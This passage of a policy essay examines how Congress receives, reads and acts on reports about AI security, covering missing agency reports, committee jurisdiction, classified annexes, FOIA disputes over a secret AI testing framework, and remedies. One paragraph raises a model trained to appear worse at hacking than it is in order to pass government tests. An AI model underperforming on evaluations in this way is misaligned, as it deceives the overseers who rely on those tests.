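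Dave Zvenyach, a government technology expert, then tried to work out what was missing from GPO's collection. Congressional Data Coalition's *Evaluating CMRA Compliance* (2026) describes how he compared the collection with the official list of reports owed to Congress, a 476-page PDF from the Clerk of the House. His software extracted 3,297 requirements from the list. Matching them to 1,057 reports by legal citation worked for only 22 percent of the reports, so he had a language model look for the requirement each report answered, one report at a time, which raised the share to 62 percent. Even so, only 266 requirements, about 8 percent, had any report in the collection.

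For the other 92 percent, agencies may have sent Congress a report without giving GPO a copy, and the law doesn't cover every requirement on the list. Software errors can also make reports look missing. An early version of the software skipped six pages printed the other way up from the rest, which contained every requirement for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But Zvenyach tried strict and generous readings of the law, and under every reading the collection had nothing for most of the requirements the law plausibly covers.

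Congressional Data Coalition's *Interview with Dave Zvenyach* gives a higher figure, that GPO has received just under a third of the reports. This figure is the number of reports divided by the number of requirements, which is misleading because several reports can fall under one requirement and almost 400 of the reports match nothing on the Clerk's list.

A bigger problem for anyone interested in AI is that the House's list, kept since 1822, leaves out reports that go to committees, as Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Changes to Statutory Process for Reexamination of Congressional Reporting Requirements* (2024) explains. The Pentagon's reports on advanced AI and autonomous weapons go to committees, and so does the annual threat assessment, so we can learn almost nothing about them from Zvenyach's 8 percent. A public list of AI reports owed, with due dates and delivery dates, would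 fit on a page or two, and a committee clerk could keep it up to date.

Agencies miss deadlines partly because little happens to them when they do. Congress can't in practice sue an agency over a late report. R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015) attributes missed deadlines for issuing regulations to unrealistic timelines and a lack of consequences. Both are common with reports too, though agencies may miss report deadlines more or less often.

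Congress can withhold money until it receives a report. The defense act for fiscal 2018 let the Army spend only half its funds for upgrading the M113 armored vehicle until it submitted a strategy for the upgrades. According to Lawfare, Congress probably can't do this often, since the president may veto the bill. But the M113 clause became law as part of an act the president wanted to sign, and a modest hold, such as one on the travel budget of the office that owes an AI report, could become law the same way.

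### Readers who can act

By the 1990s Congress suspected that it was requiring too many reports. The Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995 repealed or changed about 200 reporting requirements and told the president to list others that were wasteful. It also set the regular reports on a 1993 list to end after four years, with 32 exemptions, mostly for foreign policy and security, including reports on sending troops into hostilities. Congress later postponed the end date to May 15, 2000, according to *31 U.S.C. Chapter 11*.

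The president's list included about 400 reports. Two senators asked the relevant committees which ones they wanted to keep, which left 187 to eliminate or modify, including one on the size of a herd of elk in California. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates for Congress what bills would cost, put together an estimate of the savings. It found that agencies were already doing little or no work on about 90 percent of the reports in the bill, and that the others cost less than $50,000 a year each on average, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Federal Reports Elimination Act of 1998* (1998). Congress eventually eliminated 120 requirements and modified 11, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Unnecessary or Wasteful Reports to Congress*.

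The administration had picked out these reports as useless, so the 90 percent figure can't be generalized to all reports. Still, it suggests that an agency can quietly drop a report that no committee is waiting for.

The cleanup didn't last. The Pentagon's new reporting requirements almost tripled in the 20 years after the sunset took effect. A later law required OMB to collect agencies' suggestions for reporting requirements to cut every year. GAO's *Federal Reports* (2017) found that OMB had done so every other year, collecting 523 suggestions between 2012 and 2016. In 2014 Congress eliminated 51 requirements, 34 of which agencies had suggested cutting. Since the end of 2024, agencies have had to put their suggestions in their budget requests, where the committees that fund the agencies are more likely to notice them.

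Some reports go unread because nobody much wanted them. The Congressional Research Service points out that when members disagree about giving an official a new power, they can agree to grant it and require a report on its use. Such a report has served its main purpose once the bill passes. It can still have some effect, because an official who has to explain a decision to Congress may consider it more carefully. Other reports are hard to find. Committee staff told GAO that the Pentagon mostly sent paper copies and that the staff had no easy way to locate old ones.

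Even a legislator who reads the reports closely may not be able to do much. A committee chair can call a hearing but can't change the law alone. In *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, Ban and Hill (2025) tested how much oversight achieves by comparing congressional hearings, letters, statutes and appropriations committee reports with improper payments, which agencies make wrongly to contractors or people claiming benefits. Improper payments fell after hearings, but only slightly compared with the size of the problem.

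Ban and Hill say that almost all earlier research measures when and how Congress conducts oversight, not whether it works. Their main finding concerns hearings, so it doesn't show what a report alone can do. But improper payments should be a favorable case for oversight, because both parties dislike them and agencies have had to estimate them regularly for more than 20 years. If hearings on a problem with such clear numbers achieve little, a yearly report on AI, full of disputed judgments, seems unlikely to achieve much more.

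Opponents of more frequent reports complain that they take too much staff time at small offices and that nobody reads them. CAISI, for example, has only 20 to 30 staff. The America First Policy Institute lists 15 tasks that the 2025 action plan gave CAISI and says the office has "more missions than people", but it also wants CAISI to write a quarterly report on international AI competition for cabinet secretaries and congressional leaders on intelligence and China.

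If each of those reports took three people three weeks, the work would add up to 36 weeks of staff time a year, or about 3 percent of what a staff of 25 can do. CAISI could manage that, although the people best able to write the reports are also the ones testing the models. The approval process could easily take more staff time than the writing. The Pentagon prints a cost estimate on the cover of each report, but GAO found that the estimate leaves out department-wide review.

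The complaint about unread reports is stronger, because four long documents a year would probably get less attention than one. A short quarterly briefing avoids much of this problem, since an official needs less time to prepare it and the people in the room have to listen. Congress could then keep the written report annual and use event-triggered notifications for emergencies, which require almost no work from an office in a quiet year.

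### Who else can supply options

Even if the briefing tells a committee that an AI model can help novices work with a virus, the members still need to know what they could do about it. If they ask the Pentagon, it will probably describe what the Pentagon could do, because agencies seldom suggest giving their work to a rival or passing a law that the president opposes.

The Congressional Research Service is the quickest alternative. Its analysts can often answer a member's question within days. They set out the options and the arguments for each but don't recommend one. They can't make an agency or a company hand over test results, so they may know little more about a new model than what newspapers have reported.

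GAO has a legal right to see most agency records, and it makes recommendations. Congress sometimes has it check an agency's work. A 2018 law required the head of airport security to send GAO a strategy for inspecting trains and other surface transport, and asked GAO to review it within 180 days. Congress could ask for a similar 180-day review of the Pentagon's report on advanced AI. If that report arrives on time in January 2027, GAO's review would be ready by the end of July, five months before the committee that wrote the report expires.

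GAO is also slow, sometimes because it waits for agencies to comment on its drafts. The Pentagon usually gets 30 days. GAO (2025) reported that the average wait for the Pentagon's comments grew by about 23 percent between December 2022 and November 2024, which delayed some GAO reports to Congress.

The National Academies, a private body that Congress first chartered in 1863 to advise the government on science, assemble panels of outside experts. They are a good choice for questions on which experts disagree, such as how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. But a study often takes more than a year. President Biden called for one on AI and biological risks in his October 2023 order on AI, and the Academies published it in March 2025, after President Trump had rescinded the order.

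Congress can also create a temporary commission, as it did in 2018 with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Members of Congress appointed 12 of its 15 commissioners, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Its final report, in March 2021, was more than 750 pages long and included draft text for new laws, which made it unusually easy for Congress to use. Several of its proposals became law through the defense acts. The commission closed in October 2021, too early to report on Claude Mythos Preview. Critics objected that Schmidt was investing in AI companies while he advised the government.

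From 1972 to 1995, Congress had a permanent office to inform it about technology, the Office of Technology Assessment. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and its reports compared policy options without choosing one. The office could also contradict the executive branch. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later a defense secretary, which concluded that a near-perfect defense against nuclear missiles was too unlikely to base policy on. President Reagan was promoting such a defense, and the Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn. The office had outside experts review the paper and stood by it.

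A new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995. Its critics complained that it duplicated other agencies' work and that its studies, which often took a year or two, came too late to inform votes.

That delay would make a description of what AI models can do badly out of date, but it would do much less harm to a list of policy options. In April 2024, Senator Romney and his colleagues listed four options for who should license the most powerful models. Models have improved enormously since then, but those are still more or less the choices. Congress can therefore get its facts from quick briefings and have slower, more independent people draw up the options.

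Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it. Expanding the larger science and technology team that GAO set up in 2019 would be quicker. GAO usually audits agencies against existing rules and is less suited to devising new ones, but it already has the staff, buildings and access to records. Either body would also need to recruit people who understand frontier models, on the kind of government salaries that already put CAISI at a disadvantage.

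## Who in Congress may see the reports, and who controls what they say

The Pentagon's report on advanced AI, due in January 2027, will go to the armed services and appropriations committees. If it concludes that American developers guard their models too poorly to stop Chinese spies from stealing them, the armed services committees could tighten the rules for companies that sell to the Pentagon. But a law requiring every developer to improve its security would probably go through the commerce committees, which aren't among the recipients.

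### How Congress divides AI security

Committees mostly follow the boundaries between agencies, so Congress has split AI security almost as finely as the executive branch has.

| Subject | Main Senate committees | Main House committees |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's tests of models | Armed Services; Intelligence | Armed Services; Intelligence |
| CISA's defense of civilian networks | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
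| CAISI's tests of models | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Science, Space, and Technology |
| Rules for AI companies in general | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Energy and Commerce |
| Treasury's protection of banks | Banking | Financial Services |
| Export controls on models | Banking | Foreign Affairs |

When the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the committees in charge of export controls (last row) were Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, not the two with "Commerce" in their names.

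There are good reasons to send a report to only one or two committees. They know the subject, they have secure rooms and cleared staff, and an agency may be franker with people it deals with every week. But those committees may not be able to act on what they read. Members sometimes get around this by working with a colleague from another committee. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a joint letter on AI safety and cyber threats from the committee's top Democrat and the Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity.

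A bill called the AI Incident Reporting Act would handle this better. It would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders, as well as the relevant committees, when the department learned of a serious incident (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The leaders could then tell a committee that the law doesn't name.

Committees can also ask AI companies for information directly. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House committee staff a classified briefing on their new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI briefed several other committees the same week. The briefings were quicker than waiting for an agency, but a company chooses what to include and has a product to sell.

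### Who can read a classified report

A report that contains secrets can take three forms. The whole text may be classified, an agency may publish an unclassified summary of a classified report, or the report itself may be unclassified, with the secrets in a classified annex. Section 1535 prescribes the annex form for the Pentagon's report. That form makes disclosure the default, because the agency has to decide what to withhold rather than what to release, as it would in a summary.

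Members of Congress don't need security clearances, because their office makes them eligible to see classified material, but they aren't entitled to every document. The committee that holds a report largely controls which other members may see it, and those members usually have to read it in a secure room and leave their notes there. Staff do need clearances. Each senator can have one personal aide cleared for the most sensitive intelligence, but House members' personal aides have generally been limited to a lower level. A House member who isn't on the intelligence committee might therefore have to read a technical annex on AI without help from the aide who understands it.

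The intelligence agencies' 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons shows how much the classified and unclassified versions of a report can differ. The classified version included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which didn't think the evidence showed a full nuclear weapons program. The unclassified paper the CIA published that October dropped many of the caveats and didn't explain the bureau's objection. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. Members of Congress could have read the classified version before they voted on the war, but by most accounts only a few senators read all of it.

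### The order's classified benchmark

The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 is a good test of these rules. Two weeks after Trump signed the order, Hickok (2026) objected in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that it required no unclassified summary for Congress, gave GAO no role, and left no way to get the benchmark's criteria or results through public records requests.

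The White House order never mentions Congress. It does provide for sharing assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", so a company's engineer might receive results that the order doesn't require anyone to give to a legislator. The intelligence committees have some claim to such results because the law generally requires agencies to keep the committees informed of intelligence activities, but testing an American company's product isn't obviously an intelligence activity.

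As vice chairman of the intelligence committee, Senator Mark Warner should be among the members best informed about the NSA's work. On August 3, he and four other Democrats still had to ask which agencies and officials evaluated models and decided on restrictions. Their letter, the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. It also asked how officials record informal instructions to companies to change a model. If officials give these instructions by phone and don't write them down, there will be no record to include in a report.

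The order doesn't mention GAO either, but a committee can still ask GAO to audit the testing program, and GAO's right to see agency records comes from statute. That right is weaker at the NSA than at Treasury, because GAO may not sue for records about activities the president designates as foreign intelligence.

Hickok's third objection is wrong about the law but has been nearly right in practice. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request agency records, and an executive order can't override a statute. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the nonprofit sued on September 1 over its August request for the voluntary framework for testing models before release, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis.

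*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported in mid-September that the government had promptly released 132 pages, though Marcus thought they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response. Most of these records were messages telling AI companies which partners could get early access to a model. The framework itself was a seven-page document dated July 31.

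The government's grounds for withholding the framework include national security. That is hard to reconcile with events in August, when officials went through the text with company representatives and one of them suggested to Axios that it was unclassified. Officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, but only under stricter rules. A judge may also want a better explanation. In a 2025 case against the intelligence director's office, summarized by the Department of Justice (2025), a federal court held that "conclusory statements" could not justify similar claims of secrecy. But lawsuits and ordinary requests are both slow. The government-wide backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

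FOIA's exemptions don't apply to Congress because the act expressly does not authorize agencies to withhold information from it. The Justice Department interprets this as covering committees and their chairs, not individual members. A chair could therefore use a subpoena to seek the seven pages. In *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, Gold (2026) reported in October that two Democratic senators had asked about industry's influence on the framework. They had much less power to obtain information because their party was in the minority.

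### What an unclassified summary could contain

The argument for classifying the benchmark is that public tests would help attackers and let developers tune their models to the questions. Hickok concedes that public tests would help attackers.

Both arguments are about the tests, and neither gives much reason to hide the rest of the program. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors new technology, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding "how the program works". In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, make a similar argument. They accept that the government may need to withhold some portions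 but want policymakers to have full access while Congress is writing AI laws.

De Mooy cites encryption export rules as a precedent. For decades, these rules have set public thresholds, such as key length in bits, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. De Mooy proposes publishing the kinds of capability that lead to a review and, each year, how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

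Suppose the NSA announced that it had tested nine models and designated five, that reviews took 12 to 30 days, and that it designates any model able to break into a defended company network without human help. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful. A developer would learn which ability matters but not which tasks measure it. The developer could keep its model just below that threshold, which wouldn't be a bad result if the model really were worse at hacking. If the developer had only trained the model to appear worse, the NSA would be more likely to notice because the tasks were secret.

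Only a few companies make frontier models, so if the figures showed that the government had restricted one, thieves might work out which model was worth stealing. Publishing the figures a few months late would reduce that risk.

A summary like this would address the concern about attackers almost completely and the concern about tuning fairly well. But it wouldn't help legislators judge whether the tests are any good. If the benchmark missed attacks on water systems, for example, the published numbers would look the same. Someone with a clearance has to read the actual tests, so the summary should come with a classified annex that goes to the homeland security and commerce committees as well as the two that already oversee the NSA.

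### Who decides what a report says

Under a longstanding rule, agencies submit their proposed laws, testimony and reports on legislation to OMB before Congress sees them. This review catches mistakes and keeps two departments from announcing opposite policies. But if CAISI's experts recommended mandatory testing and the president opposed it, OMB could have the recommendation removed, and the committee might never know it had been made.

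Presidents also claim executive privilege, a right to withhold the advice they get. The Supreme Court recognized the privilege in 1974 but ruled that President Nixon's claim had to give way to the needs of a criminal trial. The privilege makes sense because aides would be less frank if they expected their memos to be read out at a hearing. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request for the framework, told The Daily Signal that the National Cyber Director's office and the agencies carrying out the order have no executive privilege. His claim seems too broad for one of the withheld records, a May draft of an executive order that includes legal discussions. It is much stronger for the finished framework, which is a set of rules for companies rather than advice.

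Some officials have another reason to soften a report because they also have to promote the technology. The Congressional Research Service says the June order has two goals, faster innovation and better security. The Super Intelligence Force has to both prevent overregulation and assess the risks. In August, officials told companies that they wouldn't publish the framework but planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

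The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. In the mid-1960s it updated a study of what a severe reactor accident could do, and the new estimates were far worse than those it had published in 1957. The commission told Congress in general terms that the damage could be greater but did not publish the updated study, which came out in 1973. The next year Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate agency. This case doesn't prove that an official with both jobs will always hide bad news, and people who promote a technology often know it best, but it is a reason not to have them write the reports to Congress alone.

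### Two cases of withheld findings

The best-documented recent case of a withheld report concerns the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. In December 2019, Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to submit an unclassified report naming those responsible. In February 2020, the director's office sent a classified annex and said it could not release anything more without endangering intelligence sources. A year later, President Biden's new director published a report of a few pages, which concluded that the Saudi crown prince had approved the operation. Congress had specified who must submit the report, when it was due and that it be unclassified, but it received the report only after a new president took office.

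CAISI's unpublished assessments are the closest example on AI. In June 2026, officials reportedly told the center to pause its public reports, and it still wasn't publishing in November, according to ABC News. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department for its "specific justifications" for blocking the reports. He also complained that the center was withholding findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content (Khanna, 2026). The pause may have been a sensible precaution while agencies worked out what to classify, but that explanation gets less convincing the longer the pause lasts. No law required the center to publish its assessments, so the pause didn't breach any reporting requirement.

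### Remedies

Requiring a named author is the easiest remedy, but it mostly helps against delay. It does little against editing, because the author's superiors can still change the text. Congress has occasionally tried to prevent this by banning the edits. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who works inside the tax agency, sends reports straight to Congress, and the law bars Treasury and OMB from reviewing them first. In 2007 Congress wrote a similar rule for the privacy officer at the Department of Homeland Security, but the Justice Department concluded that Congress could not constitutionally stop the president from supervising what the officer sent. An administration that takes this view would probably apply it to an AI report too.

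Withholding money is stronger, and it might well have produced the Khashoggi report sooner. But it doesn't ensure that a report is honest, since an agency can release its travel budget by submitting four pages with little in them. De Mooy suggests instead that repeated failures to report should end the program unless Congress renews it. This seems risky for AI testing, because an agency's failure to report would then end the tests that Congress wanted to hear about.

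Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside departments, can find out who changed a report and why, because they have access to internal drafts. If one declares a problem especially serious, the agency head must forward the finding to Congress within seven days. But most investigations take many months, and the president can remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

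Outside review is slower still but harder for an administration to control. The House Armed Services Committee proposed having GAO report on the F-35 fighter every year while the aircraft is in production. Auditors with security clearances could review the NSA's model testing annually in the same way. Review can also come from inside an agency. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, notes that the Biden White House's 2024 guidance provided for an "independent reviewing authority" to evaluate national security AI, and calls the framework in the fiscal 2026 defense act threadbare by comparison.

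Dissenting views are probably the most useful measure for the effort involved, because they add only a few pages and show legislators where to start asking questions. But the State Department's dissent from the Iraq estimate was in the classified text, where few members read it. A law on AI reports should therefore require signed assessments from each agency and also require the unclassified version to state every disagreement in the classified one, as far as secrecy allows. GAO could then compare the two versions and tell the committees within 30 days whether the public one was a fair account of the other. That is a far smaller job than auditing the whole testing program, and it would catch the fault that the Senate found in 2004, two years too late.
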